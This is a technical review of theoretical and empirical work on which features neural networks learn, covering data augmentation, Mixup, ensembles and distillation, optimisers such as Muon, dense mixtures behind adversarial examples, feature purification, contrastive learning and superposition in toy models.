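Every input in these models contains the signal. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) uses a model in which some features appear more often than others. Each input has many patches. One patch contains yvₖ, where vₖ is one of K orthogonal unit vectors that represent the features, and another contains strong noise. The remaining patches may contain faint traces of features that point to the wrong class. The common and rare features could be, for example, cows facing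 right and cows facing left, if most cows in the training images face right.

If feature k appears in a fraction pₖ of the examples, only n·pₖ examples push a neuron towards it, so the threshold has the same form as before, with n·pₖ in place of n. If the noise is ten times as long as the feature and q = 3, the network needs about 1,000 occurrences to learn the feature. If one feature appears in 2,800 of 4,000 examples and three others appear in 400 each, the network learns the first feature and memorises the other 1,200 examples.

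Shen and colleagues prove that this happens when one feature is common and the rest are rare enough. When the network first classifies every training example with a clear margin, it has learned none of the rare features and misclassifies nearly half of the new inputs that contain one. They don't rule out that the network would learn the rare features with longer training, but they expect the gradients to be small by then. The proof also assumes that d is much larger than n² and the network has only about log d neurons.

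Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images. Shen and colleagues model it as a set of transformations that turn each feature into every other feature. In the example, this gives 16,000 inputs in which each feature appears 4,000 times. The noise in each copy behaves like new noise, so each noise vector still appears in only one input. All four features are now above the threshold, and Shen and colleagues prove that the test error becomes close to zero.

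One of their experiments shows that adding examples of a common feature can fail to improve accuracy or even reduce it. They trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, on synthetic inputs of 15 pixels, one of which held the feature. They then added examples in which the feature was always at the same pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, test accuracy on balanced data stayed the same or fell, even though every added example was correctly labelled.

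Shen and colleagues tested whether augmentation can weaken a misleading feature. They added a row of random pixel values to some CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. Moving the row up or down by at most two pixels in each pass through the data improved accuracy on clean test images. The row still indicated the class and the other pixels were unchanged, so the improvement probably came from making the row harder to learn.

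In a third experiment, they compared 50,000 different CIFAR-10 images with 25,000 images plus one altered copy of each. The second set worked nearly as well. They argue that a single copy is too little to teach a general invariance. But one would expect the same result if augmentation simply acted as more data, so the experiment doesn't distinguish that explanation from theirs.

### Coupling a rare feature to a common one

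Flipping an image of a cow changes the direction it faces but not its colour. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) studies Mixup, which doesn't need a transformation that changes colour. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two examples and the corresponding averages of their labels.

In the data model, each class has a common feature and a rare one, which appears in a fraction p of inputs. Inputs also contain noise and faint traces of both classes' common features. The neurons square their inner products, so overlaps grow exponentially, at a rate of order 1 for a common feature, p for a rare one, and L²/n for the noise of a single example, where L is the length of the noise.

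The theorem takes p = n^(−3/4) and L = n^(1/4). With 10,000 examples, about ten contain a rare feature. The rare feature's overlap grows at a rate of 0.001 and the noise overlap at 0.01, so the first only doubles while the second grows a thousandfold. Zou and colleagues prove that ordinary training leaves a test error of at least p/2.01 throughout the period they analyse. This is equivalent to misclassifying about half of the inputs with a rare feature, because the faint traces determine the answer.

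With Mixup, the test error becomes nearly zero at some point in training. Some mixed inputs contain a patch of the form λv + (1 − λ)v′, where v is the common feature and v′ the rare one. A neuron that has begun to learn v responds to this patch, and the gradient adds the whole patch to its weights, including v′. The rare feature therefore grows along with the common one instead of at its own slow rate. By the end of the early phase, the rare feature's component is at least of order p times that of the common feature, which is enough to outweigh the faint traces.

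This mechanism puts the rare feature into neurons that mainly detect the common one. The network can use the rare feature, but a search for a neuron devoted to it could fail.

Zou and colleagues simulated 300 examples in 2,000 dimensions and put rare features in 10% of the examples. The noise had a length of about 6.7, so the growth rates imply that a feature must occur about 45 times to outgrow it. A class's common feature appeared about 135 times and its rare feature about 15 times. As expected, ordinary training learned the common feature well and the rare one much less. Mixup learned both, and switching it off halfway through training preserved the rare feature and strengthened the common one.

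They then trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Switching Mixup off three quarters of the way through gave better test accuracy than using it throughout. This fits the prediction that Mixup is useful mainly early in training, but it doesn't show that the networks learned rare features.

### Common features can go unlearned too

A network can fail to learn even a common feature when other features compete with it. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) considers what it calls multi-view data, in which several features indicate the same class, as wheels, windows and headlights all indicate a car.

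In their introductory example, each class has two features. Both are present in 80% of its examples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Depending on its starting weights, a network learns one of them, say the first, and so fits 90% of the examples. The gradients from those examples then fade. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the second feature from, so it memorises them, even though the second feature also appears in 90% of the class's examples. Training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 90%.

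The theorem covers k classes with two features each, where a fraction ε of the examples have only one of their class's features at full strength. A trained network learns only one of the two features for nearly every class, and its test error is between 0.49ε and 0.51ε. The training set in the main version of the theorem contains about k^0.2 single-feature examples per class, which is only about four for k = 1,000.

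Networks with different starting weights learn different features, so averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks reduces the error to at most 0.001ε. Knowledge distillation, which trains a single new network to reproduce the average's output probabilities, achieves the same bound. Those probabilities contain information that the labels lack. If a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, the average gives the image a slightly higher probability of being a cat. To reproduce such probabilities, the new network must learn both features of a class, even after it classifies all the training examples correctly.

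Allen-Zhu and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-100, using two image classifiers.

| Training method | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.4% | 71.7% |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 81.1% | 76.9% |
| Sum of ten networks, trained jointly | 73.2% | 68.9% |
| Single network distilled from the average | 79.0% | 73.7% |
| Single network distilled from another single network | 78.1% | 73.1% |

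The jointly trained sum has as many weights as the average but does worse than a single network, so size doesn't explain the benefit of averaging. The distilled networks show that a single network can hold more than it learns in ordinary training.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the information is redundant. They trained networks on the activations of an intermediate layer of an already trained network, and then on only an eighth of that layer's channels. In one configuration, using fewer channels reduced a single network's accuracy from 76.1% to 70.8%, but reduced the accuracy of an average of networks only from 80.3% to 78.8%. The results support the idea that images contain several sufficient cues and that different networks use different ones. They don't show what the cues are or that each corresponds to one direction.

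If the account is right, two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can contain different features, so failing to find a neuron for a feature in one network is only weak evidence that the feature is rare or unhelpful.

### More detailed labels

Changing the labels can change which features a network learns, because the labels determine when an example counts as fitted. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) considers two broad classes, such as cats and dogs, each divided into subclasses, such as breeds. A training image contains a feature shared by its whole class and another specific to its subclass.

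If a dataset has 100 equally common dog breeds, each breed feature appears in only 1% of dog images, while the shared dog feature appears in all of them. A network trained with the labels "cat" and "dog" can fit every example using only the shared features. If the labels are breeds instead, the shared dog feature can't distinguish a poodle from a retriever, so the gradient persists until the network learns the breed features. The poodle feature is as common as the dog feature within the images labelled "poodle".

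Hong and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained with the broad labels performs well on ordinary test images but still misclassifies a substantial fraction of hard ones, which lack the shared feature and contain distracting patterns. This holds for any training time up to a polynomial in d, which makes it stronger than Shen and colleagues' result about the moment when the training data are fitted. Training with the detailed labels makes the error small on both kinds of image, even though the final task is still to tell the broad classes apart. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis of sparse coding, the output weights are fixed and the biases follow a hand-set schedule.

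Hong and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, using labels at different levels of detail. They then fine-tuned it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet1k. Accuracy rose with the number of classes in the first stage. This agrees with the theory, but they did not measure which features the network had learned.

### Changing the optimiser

Under gradient descent, a feature's contribution to the weight update is proportional to its frequency. Other optimisers rescale the gradient, which can reduce the disadvantage of rare features. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its recent size. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Muon makes the singular values of each weight matrix's update nearly equal.

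Suppose a common pattern pushes a 2 × 2 weight matrix towards the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), scaled by 0.99, and a rare pattern pushes it towards the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), scaled by 0.01. The combined push has the rows (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1).

Gradient descent follows this push and moves 99 times as far along the common pattern as along the rare one. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which leaves only the common pattern. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain both patterns in equal amounts. Sign descent would also treat the patterns equally if each had its own entries in the matrix, so its effect on rare features depends on how the network represents them.

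*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for a model that stores facts as associations between pairs of vectors. After one step of gradient descent, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts widens as the facts' frequencies become more unequal. Muon learns all the facts about equally well, whichever vectors represent them.

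*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares how strongly networks represent broad features, which a group of classes shares, and detailed features, which belong to a single class. Let a be the strength of the broad feature, b the strength of each detailed feature, and n the number of classes in a group. The ratio of broad to detailed representation is √(a²n + b²)/b for Muon and 1 + an/b for Adam. With a = b and ten classes per group, this is about 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. Networks trained with Muon still represent the broad feature more strongly, but by a much smaller factor. Gradient descent also has a higher ratio than Muon in the theorem's setting.

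Rescaling can amplify noise as well as rare features. In the earlier case of 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, if σ is 1 and the signal lies along a single coordinate, the average of label times input is 5 on that coordinate and typically about 0.1 on each of the others. A neuron with these averages as its weights responds 2.5 times as strongly to the signal in a new input as to the noise. After one step of sign descent from very small weights, all the weights have the same size, and the response to the noise is 20 times the response to the signal. If the signal is instead spread evenly over all coordinates, sign descent does almost as well as gradient descent.

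Muon could have a similar problem when many of the small singular values it enlarges come from noise. In at least one test on images, the benefit outweighed any such harm. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports experiments on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 20 times as many training images as others. Muon, Signum (sign descent with momentum) and NMD reached similar test accuracy on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones. Its advantage was largest early in training, so part of it may come from faster learning rather than a lasting difference in which features the networks learn.

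## The small mixture of other features left in each neuron

Winning a feature doesn't make a neuron pure. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in the second phase of training, when the loss falls, a neuron that has won feature j ends up with weights proportional to

sⱼMⱼ + v, where v ≈ (k/d) Σ sᵢMᵢ

and the sum runs over the other features. As before, d is the number of possible features and k the number present in an input. The sign sᵢ is +1 if feature i makes the label +1 more likely and −1 if it makes it less likely. (For simplicity, all features here have equal influence on the label apart from this sign.) They call v a dense mixture because it contains a little of nearly every feature. It has almost no effect on ordinary inputs, but it makes the network easy to fool.

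### Why the mixture builds up

Suppose a neuron starts out perfect, with weight vector M₁ and a threshold of half a feature's strength, and that feature 1 makes the label +1 more likely. In the worked example, with d = 10,000 and k about 28, the neuron fires when feature 1 is present with a positive sign. A gradient step adds the average of label times input over those inputs. Feature 1 is present in all of them, while any other feature is present in only 0.28%, but when present it predicts the label about as well as feature 1 does. The step therefore also adds every other feature's direction, each at about 0.28% of the amount it adds along M₁. This 0.28% is the ratio k/d in the formula.

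More data doesn't remove the mixture, because the average gradient produces it. Let u be the sum of all the sᵢMᵢ. The label is the sign of ⟨u, Mz⟩, so multiplying ⟨u, Mz⟩ by the label gives its absolute value. So, apart from noise, which averages out, every example on which the neuron fires either pushes the weights towards u or leaves their component along u unchanged. A larger training set only makes the estimate of this push more precise. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the mixture forms even with unlimited data and very long training.

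Weight decay doesn't remove this mixture either. It shrinks all of a neuron's weights by the same proportion, so when the weights settle where this shrinkage balances the gradient, they are proportional to the gradient.

A small move along the direction u reduces the loss, even when the neurons already detect their features well. The gradient depends only on this, so it doesn't matter that a linear classifier using u does poorly when there is noise.

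### Weak on ordinary inputs, strong under attack

In the worked example, each of the other 9,999 features has a coefficient of about 0.0028 in v. The length of v is therefore about 0.0028 × √10,000 = 0.28, compared with 1 for the main feature. This means v makes up about 7% of the neuron's squared length.

An ordinary input contains about 28 features, each with strength 0.19 and a random sign. Their contributions to ⟨v, x⟩ mostly cancel, leaving about 0.0028 if the feature part of the input has length one. A vector of the same length that points along v gives 0.28, 100 times as much. In general, the ratio is about √d.

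An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Suppose an attacker moves an input a distance τ along v, in the direction that favours the wrong class. About 28 neurons are active, one for each feature present, and all of them contain the same mixture. The move changes each neuron's response by about 0.28τ, and these changes add up to shift the network's output by nearly 8τ. The output is normally about 1 in size, so a move of 0.13 is enough to change the predicted class, even though it changes each neuron's response by only about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the neuron's own feature.

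The same move would change the output of a network with pure features by only about 0.04. Such a network is more vulnerable to changes in the 28 features that are present. The table compares the lengths at which an attack succeeds on a typical input, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Classifier | Direction of the attack | Length needed | For d = 10,000, k ≈ 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier without noise | All features | 1/√d | 0.01 |
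| Network with dense mixtures | All features | √d/k² | 0.13 |
| Network with pure features | Features present in the input | 1/√k | 0.19 |

The thresholds already provide most of the protection, and purifying the neurons would increase the length by a factor of only about 1.4. The mixture matters only if √d/k² is smaller than 1/√k, so k must exceed d^(1/3), or about 22 here. The proof that adversarial training helps also requires k to be below about d^0.4, or 40.

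Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, between these limits and for large enough d, ordinary training (which they call clean training) gives almost perfect accuracy on unmodified inputs and almost none under attack. The theorem relies on the assumptions described earlier, including independent features, orthogonal feature directions, very small starting weights and hand-set biases. It holds even with unlimited data, so overfitting isn't the cause of the vulnerability in this model. Superposition isn't the cause either, because the feature directions are orthogonal.

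The attack direction depends on the labelling rule but not on the particular network. This would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained independently. Allen-Zhu and Li derive this explanation from the theorem, not from a transfer experiment.

### Purification by adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the training inputs with adversarial examples, which it recalculates as the network changes. The fast gradient method, one way to find them, moves each input a fixed distance in the direction that most favours the wrong class under a linear approximation. The mixture responds strongly to these inputs and contributes to errors, so gradient descent now reduces it.

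Allen-Zhu and Li analyse adversarial training that starts from a cleanly trained network. For attacks slightly shorter than 1/√k, they prove that the error under attack becomes close to zero. When training uses the fast gradient method, this protection extends to every attack of that length. The weights change by a vanishing fraction of their squared length. They call this process feature purification, in which adversarial training cleans up a small part of each feature without adding new features or removing old ones. The theorem shows that the harmful effect of the mixture disappears, but not that each weight vector becomes exactly one feature direction.

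The hidden weights have to be trainable for this to work. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that the network's neural tangent kernel, which keeps its features fixed, has an error of at least about 50% under much smaller attacks, whatever method someone uses to train it. (This result measures an attack by its largest change to any coordinate.)

They tested purification on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 under attack, with its accuracy on unmodified images in brackets.

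| Limit on the attack | Clean training | Adversarial training from random weights | Adversarial training after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 per colour value | 0.0% (93.9%) | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| 8/255 per colour value | 0.0% (93.9%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| Total length 0.5, plus noise | 0.0% (93.9%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| Total length 1, plus noise | 0.0% (93.9%) | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

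The starting point made little difference, which supports analysing adversarial training as a second stage. But the theorem doesn't predict the loss of accuracy on unmodified images. In the sparse coding model, a purified network classifies both unmodified and adversarial inputs almost perfectly. In the experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified images by 10 to 30 percentage points, so it must have done more than remove a useless mixture of other features.

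Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest a reason for the loss. Suppose each class has two features, as in the multi-view model, and the network has learned one of them. The neurons that begin to learn the second feature have mixtures that training hasn't yet purified. These mixtures can increase the error under attack by more than the new feature reduces it, so the network may not learn the second feature. Their argument is heuristic, and they misread k as the number of image classes, so it doesn't show that mixtures cause the loss.

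Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights at different stages of training to test whether purification changes only a small part of the neuron. They suggest two rough criteria: the cosine similarity should be below 0.2 between a neuron's starting and trained weights, and above 0.8 between its weights after clean training and after adversarial training. Their plots for AlexNet and ResNet-34 support this pattern.

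To study a deeper layer of ResNet-34, they first trained the network adversarially, then froze the layers below that one. They randomised the weights of that layer and those above it, and trained them cleanly and then adversarially. They stopped the final stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the first round, because with longer training individual neurons could change too much and even swap places. Stopping then made them more likely to find small changes. A cosine of 0.8 is also a fairly loose criterion, since it allows 36% of a neuron's squared length to lie outside its original direction, whereas removing the mixture in the worked example would give a cosine of 0.96.

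Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how well the learned features fit the sparse coding model. They reconstructed 100 images as combinations of first-layer features, using a method that penalises large coefficients and so favours a few active features. With the purified features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, the reconstructions used about 4% of the features on average. Features from clean training also gave sparse reconstructions, but less sparse ones, so they fit the model less well than the purified features did.

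They also reconstructed the adversarial changes from purified features. Changes that fooled cleanly trained networks needed many features, as the theory predicts, while those that fooled adversarially trained networks needed fewer and looked more like real images. This is more specific evidence for dense mixtures than the accuracy figures, because it concerns the form of the attack. However, "dense" here is relative to features that another network learned.

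### Labels that hold only on natural inputs

Suppose a researcher finds that the neuron in the worked example fires on natural inputs with feature j and on almost no others, and so labels it "detector of feature j". The label is correct for those inputs. Removing feature j from them stops the neuron from firing, so the label has causal as well as correlational support.

An input that contains every feature at less than a fiftieth of its usual strength, with signs that match those in v, can bring the neuron to its threshold. The feature part of this input has a length of about 0.33, so the neuron's response is about 0.29 × 0.33 = 0.095, which is its threshold. Feature j contributes only about 0.003 of this, so the neuron would respond almost as strongly without it. The detectors of all the other features reach their thresholds at the same time. Such an input practically never occurs in the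 data, because thousands of features would have to appear together with coordinated signs.

In a single neuron's weights, 93% of the squared length lies along one feature direction. The rest consists of thousands of coefficients below 0.003, which are easy to dismiss as noise. The mixture is much more visible across all the neurons together. In a weight matrix with one neuron per feature, the shared direction produces a singular value of about 28, while all the others are about 1. Methods that explain a network one neuron at a time could therefore overlook the strongest pattern in its weights.

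Pictures generated to excite a neuron also fall outside the range of natural inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li started from random images and changed them in 2,000 steps to increase the response of a chosen neuron deep in a network. This simple method produced patterns with no recognisable content after clean training, but recognisable parts of objects after adversarial training. They attribute the difference to dense mixtures.

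Researchers can get clearer pictures from ordinary networks by suppressing fine-grained noise or searching only among realistic images. If the explanation is right, these restrictions can hide the part of the neuron that doesn't fit its label. But a mixture with 7% of the squared length is too small on its own to make a picture unrecognisable. To do so, the mixtures in deep networks would have to be much larger, or their effects would have to build up over several layers.

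### Does adversarial training add new features?

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proposes that adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. In the paper's model, an image consists of patches, and each class has a robust feature, such as a cat's ears, that is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, that is weak but appears in many.

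Their activation function cubes small inner products, so the growth rate of a feature depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. In their simulation, the robust feature has strength 2 in one patch, which gives 8, and the non-robust feature has strength 1 in 15 patches, which gives 15. The non-robust feature therefore grows faster, and the network fits the data before it has learned much of the robust one. An attacker who can change each patch by 1.2 can then replace the non-robust feature with another class's, although the robust feature is too strong for the attacker to erase.

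Adversarial training begins the same way, but the non-robust feature stops growing once the attacks cancel its effect. The robust feature keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, this shift began after about 150 passes through the data.

The theorem doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's, because it assumes different data. Their sparse coding model has no weak, widespread features that are useful on ordinary inputs and easy to erase. Li and Li assume that such features exist and that their combined strength makes them grow faster than the other features. The data model therefore largely determines what clean training learns.

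Their experiments on real images have a similar limitation. To test for non-robust features, they altered images to produce the same internal representation as the originals in a cleanly trained network. To test for robust features, they did the same with an adversarially trained network. During clean training, networks mainly learned to classify the non-robust test images. Adversarial training improved accuracy on the robust test images and reduced it on the non-robust ones. But the robust test images were made to match the representations of an adversarially trained network, so one would expect another adversarially trained network to recognise them.

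If adversarial training only purifies neurons, a neuron's label should remain correct and apply to more inputs, but if it replaces a texture with a shape, the neuron needs a new label. By the criterion Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, the high cosines would favour purification in the layers they tested, though the way they ended training weakens this evidence. The loss of ordinary accuracy is easier to explain if the network changes which features it uses.

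*Feature Averaging* (2024) offers another explanation of adversarial examples, in which gradient descent makes each neuron's weight vector a weighted average of useful features. Such a neuron may have no dominant feature, unlike a neuron with a small dense mixture. In that case, labelling it with a single feature could be wrong even on natural inputs.

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) compare networks by their performance, regardless of how they were trained. They use nearly the same sparse coding model as Allen-Zhu and Li, and allow each neuron to combine up to m features with similar weights. Many of these networks are almost optimal on ordinary inputs, so good performance on those inputs doesn't show whether the neurons mix features. But in networks that are almost optimal under adversarial attack, nearly every neuron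 has only one feature.

To see why, suppose a neuron combines features 1 and 2. When feature 1 is present, the neuron is active, so an attacker can also change its output along the direction of feature 2. If each neuron combines m features, an attacker can use up to mk directions on an input with k features, and the damage from an attack of fixed length is proportional to √(mk) instead of √k. Combining four features in each neuron would double the damage.

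These neurons are much less pure than those in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, where the other features are hundreds of times weaker than the main one. The result extends the link between purity and robustness to more heavily mixed neurons, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find the pure solution.

### How augmentation suppresses noise directions

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by making its representations of two versions of the same input similar, while keeping the representations of different inputs apart. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) analyses it with a sparse coding model in which the noise vector is much longer than the features. The features occupy d directions in a space of many more dimensions, and the noise occupies the whole space. Wen and Li call the directions that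 contain only noise "dense features". Unlike a dense mixture, they contain no real features.

If the two versions are identical, the network can match them by their shared noise. Early in training, before thresholds matter, the similarity of a neuron's two responses is the square of ⟨w, x⟩. Its average grows with the neuron's weight along any direction in which inputs vary. Inputs vary about as much along a single noise direction as along a feature direction, but there are far more noise directions, so they dominate. Wen and Li prove that the network's representation of an input then points in almost the same direction as its representation of the noise alone. A linear classifier can't use this representation to recover labels that depend on the features.

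An augmentation called RandomMask solves this by randomly dividing the input's coordinates into two groups of roughly equal size. One version of the input keeps only the first group and the other keeps only the second, with the kept values doubled. Noise is independent across coordinates, so the noise in one version contains no information about the noise in the other. The product of a neuron's responses to the noise in the two versions therefore averages to zero, and training no longer pushes the neuron to learn noise directions.

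A feature direction is spread over many coordinates, so about half of its squared length remains in each version. After the doubling, a neuron aligned with the feature gives about the same response to both versions. The augmentation therefore breaks the correlation between the two versions' noise while preserving the correlation between their features, which Wen and Li call feature decoupling. The augmentation would also suppress a real feature that occupied a single coordinate, since only one version could contain it.

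Wen and Li prove that, with RandomMask, every feature gets at least one neuron with a large component along that feature alone. They again set the biases by hand. The components along noise directions become negligible, and a linear classifier on the learned representation can recover the labels accurately.

Contrastive learning uses no labels, so it lacks the label-driven push that produces the dense mixture in supervised training. But the theorem doesn't rule out a dense mixture of the same size. It limits the coefficient of each other feature to a small fraction of 1/√d times the neuron's length, and for large d, the k/d coefficients found in supervised training are within that limit.

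On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning without augmentation changed the weights but gave features with no recognisable content. Cropping and resizing the images produced some meaningful features, along with mixtures of colours. When Wen and Li also distorted the colours at random, these mixtures largely disappeared, and edges and shapes became clearer. Neurons in AlexNet's second to fifth layers fired on fewer images.

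Most of this evidence is visual, and firing on fewer images doesn't show that a neuron responds to only one thing. Colour can also be useful, and supervised networks learned many more colour features than the contrastive networks. An augmentation suppresses whatever it randomises, so whoever chooses it has to know which properties are irrelevant to the task.

Xing and colleagues show that adversarial training can also purify contrastive networks, mainly through pairs of different inputs. They also prove that if the hidden neurons are already pure, clean training of a new output layer makes the network robust on a new task. But the network may lose this robustness if its hidden layers are trained further. When Allen-Zhu and Li froze the lower layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 and used clean training to retrain the rest from random weights, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

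## Why one neuron comes to respond to several features

The dense mixture is too weak to make a neuron fire for other features on ordinary inputs. Yet many neurons in trained networks respond strongly to several unrelated features, and researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is superposition, where features share dimensions because the layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features and sharing can lower the loss. The other is chance, because random starting weights can lead two features to end up in the same neuron even when the layer has room for every feature. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*

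### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, in which a network has to reconstruct two independent features, f₁ and f₂, from a hidden layer that holds a single number h. Each feature is present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0).

It could store only f₁ and always treat f₂ as absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store h = f₁ − f₂, and read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel, both readings are zero, and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². For p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

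The ReLU is as necessary as the sparsity. A linear readout of h can't zero out the negative values that f₂ produces, and it explains at most half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

The best arrangement also depends on how important each feature is. Suppose errors on f₂ count v times as much as errors on f₁. Dropping f₂ gives a loss of vp, dropping f₁ gives a loss of p, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + v)p². Sharing is best when p is below both v/(1 + v) and 1/(1 + v). For equally important features this means below 1/2, but if one feature is ten times as important as the other, p must be below about 0.09. All three losses change smoothly with p and v, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where the two lowest losses cross.

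The toy model of Elhage and colleagues extends this to n features in m dimensions:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error weighted by importance. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. When only feature i is present, with value 1, the ReLU for output j has input Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ. For j ≠ i, the term Wᵢ · Wⱼ is interference. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too, though the bias also shrinks output j when feature j is present. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and representing more than m features never lowers the loss.

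Elhage and colleagues trained this model with five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the others. At S = 0.8, it stored the top four as two pairs of opposite directions. At S = 0.9, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

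They also trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The network either ignored this feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes, which they call a phase change. Their theoretical version compares only three candidate solutions. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published with the original work, where an exact calculation for a version without biases shows a fourth regime. When both features are common and important, their weights can line up in the same direction, so the network confuses them.

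Which features share a dimension depends partly on the data. In further experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where they interfere least. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, and side-by-side directions if there wasn't. With still less room, the network stored only their sum.

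### Capacity and marginal returns

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

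At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't lower the loss. All features that have a fraction of a dimension must therefore benefit equally from a little more. Such an allocation can be a stable optimum if each further bit of capacity helps less than the one before. If each further bit helps more, moving capacity from one feature to another keeps lowering the loss until one has a full dimension and the other has none.

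To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model in which the target is Σ vᵢxᵢ² and the network's output is ‖Wx‖² plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where k is the average of a feature's fourth power, called its kurtosis. The first term is the cost of giving features the wrong strength, which includes leaving them out, and the second is the cost of overlap. A rare feature has to be large when it does appear in order to have variance one, so its kurtosis is high. Making features rarer therefore raises the cost of leaving them out relative to the cost of overlap.

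Returns diminish only if k is above 3. If a feature has one fixed size when present and either sign is equally likely, then k = 1/p, so features share dimensions only if p is below 1/3. Which features share also depends on a cutoff λ, which varies with the number of available dimensions. Features with importance above λ get their own dimension, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share. The sharing features differ in importance by at most a factor of two for p = 0.2, and by at most a factor of about 50 for p = 0.01. Rarity therefore greatly widens the range of importance over which features share, but even very rare features can have their own dimension if they are important enough.

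### From dimensions to neurons

Neither model explains why a neuron responds to several features, because rotating all the hidden directions together leaves the output unchanged. How features line up with hidden units is therefore arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues removed this freedom by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, so that the alignment affects the output.

They gave this network five neurons and ten features, each 25% less important than the one before. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

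| Probability that a feature is present | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 8 in five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | none | all 10, each represented by a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, so they can represent ten features with a different pair for each. Each neuron then responds to four features, and one can identify a feature only by looking at two neurons together. A layer can also contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, with the important features in the monosemantic ones.

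The hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task. Elhage and colleagues found that the network avoids its effect whenever possible, for example by using positive biases to keep every neuron active. The exact codes in the table may therefore be specific to this model.

### Whether training finds the best arrangement

Theorists have proved more about the best solutions than about whether gradient descent reaches them. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses the toy model with equally important features and the activation function t^q in place of the ReLU, where q is odd. If feature directions can't overlap, the largest possible reduction in loss is of order pm, where m is the number of dimensions. If they can overlap, it is of order pm^q, provided the features are rare enough (p at most about m^(−q)) and there are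 more than m^q of them. For q = 3 and 100 dimensions, superposition therefore increases the largest possible reduction by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants. In the linear case, q = 1, it gives no advantage.

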